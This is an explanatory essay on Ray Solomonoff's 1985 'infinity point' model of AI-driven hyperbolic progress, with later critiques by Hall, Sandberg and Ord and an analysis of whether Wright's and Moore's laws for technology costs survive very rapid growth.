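# The infinity point: do power laws of technological progress hold when progress becomes very fast?

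## What is the infinity point, and which laws of progress does it put in doubt?

The infinity point is a date at which a model of technological progress predicts an infinite rate of progress. The name comes from the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who used it in a 1985 essay on how soon artificial intelligence would arrive. In his model, computers become good enough to do the work of computer scientists, this added labor makes computers improve faster, and the rate of progress becomes infinite some years later.

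Most technological forecasting assumes that a regularity in past data will continue, for instance that the cost of computing will keep halving every few years. Most such regularities can be extended indefinitely, at least on paper, but a few reach infinity on a particular date and give no predictions after it. Since the world presumably continues past that date, something in the forecast must be wrong. The error could be in the regularity that implied the date, in the other regularities that forecasters rely on, or in both.

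Solomonoff (1926–2009) came to the subject from the theory of prediction. He took part in the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), he raised the problem there of predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning alone. His answer, first published in 1960, was algorithmic probability, which treats a sequence of symbols as probable if short computer programs can produce it. Every program that produces the sequence counts, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. He built a method of prediction on this theory, called universal induction, which weights every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. His wife Grace Solomonoff's biography of him, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), describes the infinity point as an early version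 of the "Singularity" that the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made popular.

The idea of machines that improve machines predates the 1985 essay. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought clever people easily missed this step. B. V. Bowden, for example, had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make people the usual way. Good answered that for perhaps double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. But his argument doesn't establish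 how fast machines would improve. Progress might climb steadily at a higher rate or accelerate far more violently, and a formula is needed to distinguish the two.

### How a quantity reaches infinity on a date

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage every year and so has a constant doubling time. Neither reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth can do so only if its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite number of years.

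Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and takes 40 years to double, then 20 years to double again, then 10, then 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 80 years, so by year 80 the quantity has doubled infinitely many times. The table compares it with a quantity that doubles every 10 years and one that gains 1 every 10 years.

| Year | Years left until year 80 | Linear: gains 1 every 10 years | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Hyperbolic: doubling times 40, 20, 10, 5 … |
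|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| 60 | 20 | 7 | 64 | 4 |
| 70 | 10 | 8 | 128 | 8 |
| 75 | 5 | 8.5 | 181 | 16 |
| 79 | 1 | 8.9 | 239 | 80 |
| 79.9 | 0.1 | 8.99 | 254 | 800 |
| 80 | 0 | 9 | 256 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity, in the last column, grows slowly for most of the period. It takes 70 years to catch up with linear growth, and it stays behind exponential growth until less than four months before the end.

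The column of years left explains the pattern. With 80 years left the quantity is 1, with 40 left it is 2, with 20 left it is 4. Halving the time left doubles the quantity, so the product of the two is always 80. Writing τ for the time left, the quantity is 80/τ, which is an inverse power of the time left (here the first power). The general form is

N = K/τ^k, with τ = t0 − t,

where t0 is the singular date, K sets the scale and k sets the steepness. With k = 2, halving the time left would quadruple the quantity. Growth of this form is hyperbolic growth.

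The quantity's percentage growth rate is k/τ. In the example, the annual rate is 1.25% at the start, 20% with five years left and 100% with one year left. Because τ equals 80/N, the rate is also N/80, so it rises in proportion to the quantity N. Feedback produces a hyperbola if having more researchers, or more computing power, proportionally raises the percentage rate at which researchers or computing power grow.

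Exponential and hyperbolic growth look different on a chart. With ordinary time on the horizontal axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, while hyperbolic growth bends upwards until it is vertical at t0. With logarithmic scales on both axes and the time left until t0 on the horizontal axis, hyperbolic growth is a straight line with slope −k, and exponential growth flattens out as t0 approaches. Drawing the second chart requires choosing t0 first, and a wrong choice bends the hyperbolic line. A straight line on this chart is therefore weaker evidence of hyperbolic growth than it looks, because whoever drew it was free to pick the t0 that made it straight.

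In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes a chart that avoids this problem by plotting 1 divided by the quantity against ordinary time. When k is 1, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that slopes down to zero at the singular date. In the example, the line falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 in year 40, 0.25 in year 60 and 0 in year 80. The chart helps only if k is 1 or close to it.

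Rising growth rates alone do not show that growth will become infinite at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes super-exponential growth, which overtakes every exponential because its percentage rate rises without limit, from singular growth, which passes every finite level before some finite date. Hyperbolic growth is the most common form of singular growth. All singular growth is super-exponential, but the reverse is false. Ord gives the example of an AI system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the system's capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After three years it is about 10^28 times its starting value, but it remains finite at every date.

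### Three different inverse-power laws

The phrase "inverse-power law" is confusing here because it can refer to three regularities that have little in common except the form of their equations.

1. **The experience curve, or Wright's law: c = a/x^b.** The unit cost c of a product falls as an inverse power of x, the total amount ever produced. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled* gives the standard example. A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to b ≈ 0.32.
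2. **Hyperbolic growth: N = K/τ^k.** The quantity rises as an inverse power of the time left. The best-known case is world population, which several researchers fitted to a curve of the form C/(T − t), as Anders Sandberg recounts in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.
3. **The scaling law of AI: L = a/C^α.** An AI model's prediction error L falls as an inverse power of the computing power C used in training (or of the amount of data, or the size of the model). If α were 0.05, for instance, ten times the computing power would lower the error by about 11%.

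Only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a specific date. The experience curve relates cost to production and the scaling law relates error to computing power, so neither predicts when production or computing power will next double. Our World in Data points out that Moore's law describes technological change as a function of time, while the solar example uses accumulated experience.

An infinity point could break a law that ties price to time while leaving the experience curve intact. Suppose the total number of solar panels ever made doubles every three years. The experience curve then gives a 20% price cut every three years, which is a constant percentage fall over time, as in Moore's law. If the total instead follows the hyperbolic column of the table, it doubles each time the time left until year 80 halves. Each doubling still cuts the price by 20%, and the price reaches zero in year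 80. The experience curve holds throughout, but the price falls by a growing percentage each year instead of a constant one.

Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, describes the same effect for computing speed, using a version he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and traces back to Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research work. Once the researchers are programs running on those same computers, each doubling still takes two years of their own time, but the first takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. Hutter remarks that Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect.

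So an infinity point most obviously threatens laws that describe progress as a function of calendar time. Laws based on effort or output could in principle still hold, but whether they would is an empirical question. A factory that makes in one month what it used to make in ten years may not learn ten years' worth of lessons in that month, and then its costs would fall more slowly than the experience curve predicts.

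### What people mean by "singularity"

Most later writers call the subject "the singularity", but the word has become confusing. It has a clear meaning in mathematics, where it is a point at which the value of an otherwise finite function becomes infinite. Sandberg found nine meanings in writing about technology and sorted the main ones into three groups.

The first group is accelerating change: exponential or super-exponential growth in technology, with the economy and society changing alongside it. Sandberg names Kurzweil as a proponent. The second is the prediction horizon, a time beyond which rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. The third is Good's intelligence explosion, leading to superintelligence. Outside these groups, Sandberg lists, among others, the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where acceleration turns into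 deceleration, and a crisis caused by growing complexity. He also lists literally infinite progress, where the rate goes to infinity in finite time, but writes that "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". He gives Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory as a possible exception, but it concerns the last moments of a collapsing universe and has no bearing on AI forecasts.

These senses of "singularity" have different implications for extrapolation. Change can accelerate while every trend line stays on course, but a prediction horizon implies that the lines become useless. If the singularity is an inflexion point, growth is about to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what the word suggests to most people. An author can also hold one sense without the others. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the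 essence of the Singularity, and that does not require any rate to become infinite.

Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss it as unphysical. Solomonoff's model does involve a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg classifies the model under accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress.

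Even so, the people who propose such models do not expect the quantity to become infinite. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and expected growth by a factor of at least 100 instead. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), Eray Özkural likewise expects only a finite, though significant, improvement in practice. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense, but adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the change could still be vast. Ord is not sure whether anyone in the field believes that the quantity will actually go to infinity.

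### What is left to test

Without the literal infinity, two claims remain, and people often run them together.

The first claim is that ordinary laws of progress fail near a singularity. It comes from Solomonoff's remark that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He was referring only to the equations that produced the infinity, and he singled out the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing. His remark does not imply that the experience curve for solar panels or the scaling law for AI models must also fail. The broader claim that regularities in general stop working when progress becomes very fast needs separate evidence.

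The second claim is that we can learn something about the future from a fitted singular date. The case for this is better than the impossibility of infinity might suggest. Sandberg compares growth models with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which are good theories even though they contain singularities. The singularities mark the limits of where the theories apply. Ord adds that a hyperbola may fit for only a short stretch of time and still fit over a huge range of values. The table supports this, since a model that broke down one month before year 80 would have been right until the quantity was 960 times its starting value, which is very good for most practical purposes.

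The date of the infinity point is also hard to determine. Heylighen warns that the date may change, or there may be none at all, depending on which variable one considers most important and which data one collects. One of his examples is a chart by Peter Peeters of the delay between a dozen fundamental discoveries and their practical use. The delays fall along a line that reaches zero in 2000. Heylighen does not read this as a forecast of infinite progress, and a quarter of a century after that date, inventions still take time to reach the market. Peeters also used the method to "predict" crises that had already happened, including the First World War and the recessions of 1930 and 1974, but the Second World War did not fit.

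The modest version of the claim, that the date marks only some change of regime, has another problem. Almost every trend changes eventually, so a forecast that this one will change before a given year is hard to get wrong. To be useful, the forecast must also specify how close to the singular date the curve should keep fitting, or which way the trend will break. Solomonoff's essay provides some of this, since it identifies the assumption most likely to fail and how much growth to expect before it fails.

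## How did Solomonoff get an infinite rate of progress at a finite date?

Solomonoff's model connects two processes. Money buys computing power, which adds machine researchers to the human ones, and researchers make computing power cheaper. Either process alone gives ordinary growth, but when each speeds up the other, the rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date.

### The two equations

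The clock starts at t = 0, when machines that can do a computer scientist's work exist and are cheap enough to buy in bulk. Solomonoff writes c for the size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines together, and sets it to 1 at the start. He writes x for the computing power that a dollar buys, which is also 1 at the start, and R for the rate of spending on AI computers. The first equation is

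dc/dt = Rx.

The community grows at a rate equal to the spending times x, the amount each dollar buys. If x never changed, the community would grow linearly, gaining the same number of machines every year.

The second equation is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The left side is the percentage growth rate of x, so the cost of computing falls faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff assumed that a community of size 1 halves the cost every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.1733. A community twice as large halves it every two years, and one four times as large halves it every year.

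To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first. The x cancels and leaves dx/dc = Ac/R. Each addition to the community therefore comes with a rise in x that is proportional to the size the community already has. Adding up those rises from c = 1 gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R),

and putting this x back into the first equation gives Solomonoff's result:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

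At the start the squared term contributes nothing and the community grows at the rate R. Once c is well above 1, it grows by about (A/2)c², a percentage rate of (A/2)c. Because that rate rises in proportion to c, the curve becomes a hyperbola. If R is zero, nobody buys a machine, c stays at 1, and computing keeps getting cheaper at the old pace forever. But any positive R, however small, lifts c above 1, and the squared term eventually dominates its growth.

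Much of the growth depends on the feedback. If the cost of computing halved every four years whatever the machines did, then with R = 0.1 the community would grow to 4.3 times its original size in eleven years and would never become infinite. With the feedback, the same spending makes the community infinite in eleven years.

Near the end, c is close to (2/A)/τ, or about 11.5/τ, where τ is the time left in years. This expression doesn't contain R, so spending determines when the final climb happens but not its shape. Computing power per dollar climbs even more steeply, in proportion to 1/τ².

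### What R means in money

R = 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting price, to buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 million dollars in 1985. He counted the community as 10,000 such machines, which would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about 1,000 over forty years, so the same machines would cost 100 million dollars in 2025, or 10,000 dollars each.

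He then supposed that someone spends 10 million dollars a year from that point. This is a tenth of 100 million, so R = 0.1, and he put the infinity point about 11 years later, in 2036. Total spending up to the infinity point would be only about 110 million dollars, which is a reason to doubt the result.

Solomonoff gave times for three values of R. The equation also has an exact solution. With q = 2R/A − 1, the time to infinity is

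T = (2/A) · arctan(√q)/√q,

and when q is negative, the same formula holds with artanh(√|q|)/√|q| in place of the arctangent term. The table adds three values of R that he did not try.

| R | Spending per year | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $100,000 | | 33.9 years |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
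| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 100 | $10 billion | | 6 months |
| 1,000 | $100 billion | | 2 months |

His printed times are all about a tenth of a year too long, which doesn't affect the argument. Perhaps he solved the equation numerically in small steps, since a simple method of that kind lags behind a curve this steep. Sandberg repeats the printed values in his review.

Spending has a much larger effect. At high budgets, the time to infinity falls roughly as the square root of spending, so spending a hundred times as much makes it ten times shorter. At low budgets, cutting spending tenfold adds about 13 years. If the price of computing halves every four years, it also takes about 13 years to fall tenfold, so the smaller budget adds only the time spent waiting for prices to fall.

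The 2036 date therefore depends mostly on Solomonoff's assumed budget of 10 million dollars a year. Large technology companies together now spend far more than 100 billion dollars a year on data centers. If the rest of Solomonoff's assumptions had held in 2025, that money would have produced an infinite rate of progress before spring of that year. It didn't, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Either 10,000 dollars did not buy a machine that could replace a computer scientist, or extra researchers do not cut the halving time in the way the second equation describes.

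### How far the model can run before it breaks

Solomonoff saw the exponential fall in the cost of computing as the weak point of his equations. He wrote that the fall had lasted up to 1985 only because radically new technologies kept arriving: first vacuum tubes, then transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integrated circuits. He saw several candidate technologies that could continue it for several more orders of magnitude. For technologies that nobody had discovered yet, he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past".

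The exact solution for R = 0.1 shows when the model reaches the hundredfold growth Solomonoff expected within the eleven years, and what computing would have to be like then.

| Time left until infinity | Size of community, c | Computing power per dollar, x | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.7 years | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 14 months | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
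| 6 weeks | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 4 days | 1,000 | 870,000 | 1.5 days |

The community takes more than five years to double for the first time, but later grows from 10 to 100 in about a year. It passes 100 only six weeks before the infinity point, so in theory the equations could stop holding then and Solomonoff would still get his factor of 100.

But the last column shows that they would probably fail sooner. When c is 100, the cost of computing halves every two weeks, so somebody has to design, manufacture and install better chips within each two-week period. Ord argues more generally that growth cannot be singular unless the time for one pass around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. A separate weakness is that the second equation assumes the hundredth halving is no harder to achieve than the first.

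Cost also falls by a factor of 8,700, on top of the factor of 1,000 that Solomonoff had already assumed between 1985 and 2025. The total fall is almost seven orders of magnitude, which is a lot to expect from the technologies he could see in 1985.

A fairer test of his forecast assumes that nobody can replace a generation of chips in less than a year, so the halving time falls from four years to one and stays there. The community reaches this limit after about eight years, when c is 4, and then grows exponentially without ever becoming infinite. But c still passes 100 about 13.7 years after the start, in late 2038 on his figures, less than three years later than in the original model. Solomonoff's factor of 100 therefore depends on the cost of computing continuing to fall and on machine researchers being as good as human ones, but not on the infinity.

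To illustrate what a hundredfold increase in the scientific community would mean, Solomonoff listed advances of the previous century, including relativity, automobiles, airplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and large digital computers. The larger community might produce a comparable list in a single year. He expected severe "future shock", and pointed out that people had made poor use of nuclear energy even though they had many years to think about it.

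### Two afterthoughts

After the essay had gone to press, Solomonoff added two corrections that push the date in opposite directions.

First, Solomonoff might have set the price of brain-equivalent hardware too low, by a factor of 3 to 10. If the price halves every four years, a price 3 times higher would take about 6 years to fall to the level he assumed, and a price 10 times higher would take about 13 years. This alone would move the infinity point from 2036 to between 2042 and 2049.

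The second was that he had probably overestimated how large a machine is needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and "probably much more". Two scientists who work separately produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate very well produce far more than that. Human scientists communicate mainly through speech and writing, which carry little information, and have poor access to each other's nonverbal concepts. The parts of a single large machine could share everything in full detail. Solomonoff concluded that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive at science.

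Solomonoff thought that the two corrections partly cancel, and they do for the starting date. The second one also changes the equations, although he didn't rewrite them. If the output of a community of size c grows as c^p with p above 1, the rate of improvement in computing becomes Ac^p, and the same derivation as before gives growth proportional to c^(p+1) instead of c². The curve still reaches infinity at a finite date, but it climbs more abruptly. The argument assumes that the problems of computer science get easier when one mind can hold all the pieces. Solomonoff supported this assumption with the human comparison but gave no data.

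### The milestones

The equations cover only the last stage of a longer forecast. Solomonoff listed seven milestones, from A to G, and estimated most of the gaps between them, but he did not give calendar years for the later ones. The transcriber of an online edition of the essay added the date ranges in the fourth column by applying his estimated gaps to the earliest and latest dates for milestone B.

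| Milestone | What it requires | Solomonoff's own timing | Transcriber's dates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Modern AI begins at Dartmouth | 1956 | 1956 | Reached |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 | 1986–2035 | Disputed |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B | 1991–2045 | Reached, with human help |
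| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | With C | 1991–2045 | Reached |
| E | Problem solving near human level in the machine's own fields | A few years after C and D | 2001–2055 | Reached in some fields |
| F | Capacity near that of the computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E | 2011–2065 | Unclear |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after t = 0 | 2022–2076 | Not reached |

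The earliest dates in the later ranges don't fit Solomonoff's own prices. If F had arrived in 2011, ten thousand machines would have cost about 1.1 billion dollars. With a budget of 10 million dollars a year, reaching infinity would then have taken about 22 years. That rules out the transcriber's date of 2022 for G unless the budget was much larger.

It is also unclear which milestone belongs at t = 0. The transcriber uses F, but Sandberg uses E, near-human machine intelligence. The equations fit Sandberg's choice, since they start with c = 1, before the machines have added anything. But the essay suggests that the ten thousand machines already exist at t = 0. In that case c should start at 2, and the infinity point comes after 8.4 years, in 2033. Dowe (2013), in the introduction to the Solomonoff memorial volume *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, puts the infinity point somewhere between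 E and F, loosely when machines are as smart as humans. This is much earlier than in the equations, where a community with twice its original capacity is still more than five years from infinity.

As of late 2026, Solomonoff's dates for the milestones have held up better than the order he expected. He called B "the most critical bottleneck" and expected the practical milestones to follow from it. AI systems have plainly passed D without B, since they can read almost any text and use it. The best systems are at E or beyond in mathematics and programming, though their performance is more uneven in other work. Solomonoff allowed that the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored large numbers of rules taken from human specialists, might lead to something superficially like E without a general theory. He doubted that this would work, because the rules imitate conscious reasoning and much of human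 thought is unconscious. He was right about that, and also right that a machine would have to learn English, since nobody could program all the ways meaning depends on context.

Whether anyone has achieved B depends on what counts as a theory. Eray Özkural's *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* counts Solomonoff's universal induction, together with Leonid Levin's method for searching through programs, as the general theory. On that reading, B had already been achieved when Solomonoff's essay forecast a wait of up to 50 years, so the forecast makes little sense. Solomonoff evidently meant something more practical, since his requirements included methods for implementing the theory on real computers.

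F is the hardest to judge, because the capacity of a whole research community has no obvious unit. But Solomonoff's equations do provide a test. When machines add as much research capacity as humans already supply, the cost of computing should halve twice as fast. The test for G is cruder. It requires a century's worth of inventions in about a year, and the world of 2026 is nowhere near that.

The ten years between E and F now look too long, at least for the number of machines. Solomonoff expected people to build ten thousand copies one after another while hardware got cheaper. He already knew that only the first machine would be expensive to train, because the contents of its memory could be copied into the next. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that shortly after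 AI research is automated, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If so, the community starts far above c = 2, and most of the slow early part of Solomonoff's curve disappears.

### Hall's revision

J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California, revisited the forecast about 25 years later in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (Hall 2013), a chapter of the same memorial volume. He judged that A was still the only milestone anyone had reached, and he moved B from near the beginning of the list to near the end. Engineers built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the principles of thermodynamics, so Hall expected people to build working AI by trial and error before anyone had a proper theory of it, which was a better guess than Solomonoff's. Hall also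 merged C and D, because most of what people learn comes from other people and from books, and he treated E, F and G as depending mainly on how much processing power one can afford.

The first of Hall's two objections to the infinity is that faster computing is only one of many feedback loops in technology. Most of the others include slow physical steps, such as building the equipment that makes chips or transporting raw materials and finished machines. If everything else sped up, any one of these steps would become the bottleneck. This is a more concrete version of Solomonoff's own warning, and it is consistent with the two-week halving time in the table above.

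The second objection is that the model uses up infinite physical resources in a finite time. Hall had restated the model as a series of computer generations, each arriving in half the time of the one before and costing the same amount. Infinitely many such generations would cost an infinite amount. But Solomonoff's equations fix the spending per year, and the total is finite, at 110 million dollars. The computing power each dollar buys becomes infinite instead. This is no more believable, but the problem then lies in the assumption that Solomonoff had already marked as the weak one.

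Hall then looked for an industry where computers already help to improve computers, and chose American semiconductor manufacturing. Over about 15 years its annual output stayed near 75 billion dollars. It spent 28% of that on capital equipment and research, and the number of production workers held steady at about 85,000. The number of other workers fell from 93,000 in 1997 to 62,000 in 2007. Meanwhile the computing power that 1,000 dollars would buy rose slightly faster than exponentially. Hall fitted it with

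Q(t) = 10^(0.000723t² − 2.69t + 2496),

where t is the calendar year and Q is in operations per second.

The t² in the exponent makes growth faster than exponential, but Q is finite in every year, so there is no singularity. The acceleration is also very mild. On Hall's curve, computing power per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years in 1985 and every 1.4 years in 2011, and the doubling time doesn't reach one year until about 2069. If chip-design software was doing the work of additional engineers, as Hall believed, the resulting feedback was far too weak to produce hyperbolic growth by any date relevant here.

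The data are too weak to settle this. Hall took the figures before 2000 from Kurzweil and those for 2004 and 2011 from two computers he built, so the slight upward bend depends partly on his own machines. The workforce figures also cover only the United States, while the industry was expanding in Asia.

By Hall's estimate, Solomonoff was far too pessimistic about how fast computation would get cheaper. Its cost had fallen by a factor of 152,000 since 1985, whereas Solomonoff's assumption that it would halve every four years gives a factor of about 90. But Hall also thought that a human-level AI would need about 10^14 operations per second, which on his curve would have cost hundreds of billions of dollars in 1985, and Solomonoff's figure was only 10 million. The two errors nearly cancel by 2026, when Solomonoff's assumptions put the hardware for one human-level machine at about 8,000 dollars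 and Hall's put it at 1,000. The agreement between their dates is therefore much less impressive than it looks, because Solomonoff and Hall disagree about almost everything used to calculate them.

Hall predicted a change from one exponential rate to a faster one, rather than an infinity point. He expected programs that learn from human writing to appear in the 2010s or 2020s, and their economic value to attract capital as the internet had in the 1990s. Within a decade, programs would be working as scientists, engineers, doctors and lawyers. By about 2030, manufacturing would begin to improve as fast as computing. Growth in the economy as a whole, which he put at roughly 5% a year, would rise to between 70% and 100%, probably in the 2030s or 2040s. The first two steps have happened more or less on schedule. The others depend on factories that can reproduce themselves about as fast as chips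 improve, and the progress of language models is little evidence that factories will do this.

Hall also doubted that a single human-level machine would be enough to start the process. He noted that small isolated societies, such as Aboriginal Tasmania, have lost technologies instead of inventing new ones. He took this as a sign that self-sustaining progress needs a community above some critical size, and guessed that the threshold is closer to F than to E, or even beyond F.

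### Dates from the brain's hardware

Solomonoff's price for a brain belongs to a method of forecasting in which people estimate when computers will match the human brain and expect AI to follow. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Solomonoff used much the same method in 1985, three years before Moravec's first prediction.

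Özkural applied it to energy instead of price. In the 2011 preprint of *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, he estimated that the brain performs about 5 teraflops per watt, where a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. NVIDIA's Fermi graphics chips performed about 6 gigaflops per watt, roughly 830 times less. At the 85% yearly improvement in NVIDIA's projections, he expected chips to match the brain in 12 years, by 2023. Jonathan Koomey's historical trend, in which efficiency doubles every year and a half, gave 2026.

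Those years have now arrived, and whether he was right depends on the kind of arithmetic. NVIDIA's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts. In 32-bit arithmetic it delivers a little under 0.1 teraflops per watt, about a sixtieth of Özkural's figure for the brain. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training it delivers about 2.2, which is within a factor of three of his figure. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough to run some AI models, it delivers about 9, which exceeds his figure. Much of the gain since Fermi has come from using less precise numbers. Nobody knows how many bits of precision an operation in the brain corresponds to, so there is no clear date on which chips caught up.

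Özkural called this energy threshold a weak condition for the infinity point. He reasoned that even if every mathematical approach to AI failed, people could then simulate human brains faster than real brains run and with less energy, and the simulations would spread because their intellectual work would be cheap. But that requires a complete and efficient simulation of a human brain, which does not exist. The AI systems of 2026 came instead from training on large amounts of text and other data.

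All of these forecasts lack support for the step from cheap hardware to capable software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the argument it attributes to Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge: hardware will exceed the brain's processing power at a low price within several decades, the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Only the first premise is extrapolated from a trend. The two decades for software are a guess, and Solomonoff's range of 1 to 50 years for milestone B shows that he thought nobody could narrow it much.

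## Do ordinary technologies follow power laws, and do the laws survive rapid change?

Forecasters mainly use two rules to predict how the cost of a technology falls. Under Moore's law the cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. The two rules fit about equally well for most products, so the choice between them rarely matters. It would matter a great deal near an infinity point, because production could then grow much faster than before, and Wright's law would predict a much faster fall in cost than Moore's law.

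Theodore Wright proposed his law in 1936 after studying how airplane manufacturers' costs fell. In symbols,

cost = aQ^(−b),

where Q is the total number of units ever made, a sets the scale and b measures how quickly the cost responds. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20% cut per doubling means 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b ≈ 0.32. A product that costs $100 after the first 1,000 units will cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. Each further saving takes more units than the last, and manufacturers would have to make about 1.3 million units to get the cost down to $10.

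In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law turns into Moore's law if production grows exponentially. Suppose Q = Q0·e^(gt), so that total production grows at the rate g. Then

cost = aQ0^(−b) · e^(−bgt),

and the cost falls exponentially at the rate bg. Calling that rate m gives b = m/g, so Wright's exponent is just the ratio of two growth rates. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated both rates for 51 products and also fitted b directly. The table gives six of them, with the rates converted to ordinary percentages.

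| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in total production | b from the ratio m/g | b fitted directly | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM memory chips | 36% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Primary aluminum | 2% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 13% |
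| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

The two estimates of b agree well except for wind turbines, whose output grew very unevenly. The fall in cost per doubling ranges from 5% to 44% in this table alone, so the 20% figure is not universal. A few products have exponents well above 1. Milk's is 2.6, mostly because milk production hardly grows. The exponent is then a slow fall in cost divided by an even slower rise in output.

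### What happens when production grows hyperbolically

Now suppose that total production follows a hyperbola instead, Q = K/τ^k, where τ is the time left until the singular date. Wright's law then gives

cost = aK^(−b) · τ^(bk).

The cost falls as a positive power of the time left, τ, and reaches zero on the singular date. The experience curve still holds, but the cost no longer falls exponentially with time, because its yearly rate of decline, bk/τ, rises without limit as that date approaches.

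The table shows how this would look to a forecaster if b = 0.32 and k = 1, with 80 years to go. The last column extrapolates the exponential that passes through the costs at the start and after 40 years.

| Time left | Total production | Cost under Wright's law | Cost forecast by Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 years | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 years | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| 10 years | 8 | 51 | 68 |
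| 5 years | 16 | 41 | 66 |
| 1 year | 80 | 24 | 64 |
| 1 month | 960 | 11 | 64 |

Twenty years before the end, the exponential forecast is only about 12% too high, but a month before the end it is almost six times too high. A Wright's law forecast based on the actual production figures would have no error.

In this example, cumulative production rises 960-fold while the cost falls only to a ninth of its starting value. Buyers therefore have to spend about 100,000 times as much per year in the last month as they did at the start, so an experience curve this steep can't produce the hyperbola by itself.

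How steep would it have to be? If buyers spend a fixed amount B every year, they get B/cost units, and so

dQ/dt = (B/a)Q^b.

This reaches infinity in finite time only if b is greater than 1, meaning each doubling of production more than halves the cost. Transistors come fairly close, with cost falling 44% per doubling, but solar modules and beer do not. With b below 1 and a fixed budget, production keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls.

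### How well the laws predict

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each law only to the data before some past year and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. Prediction error typically differed about ten times as much between two technologies as between two laws.

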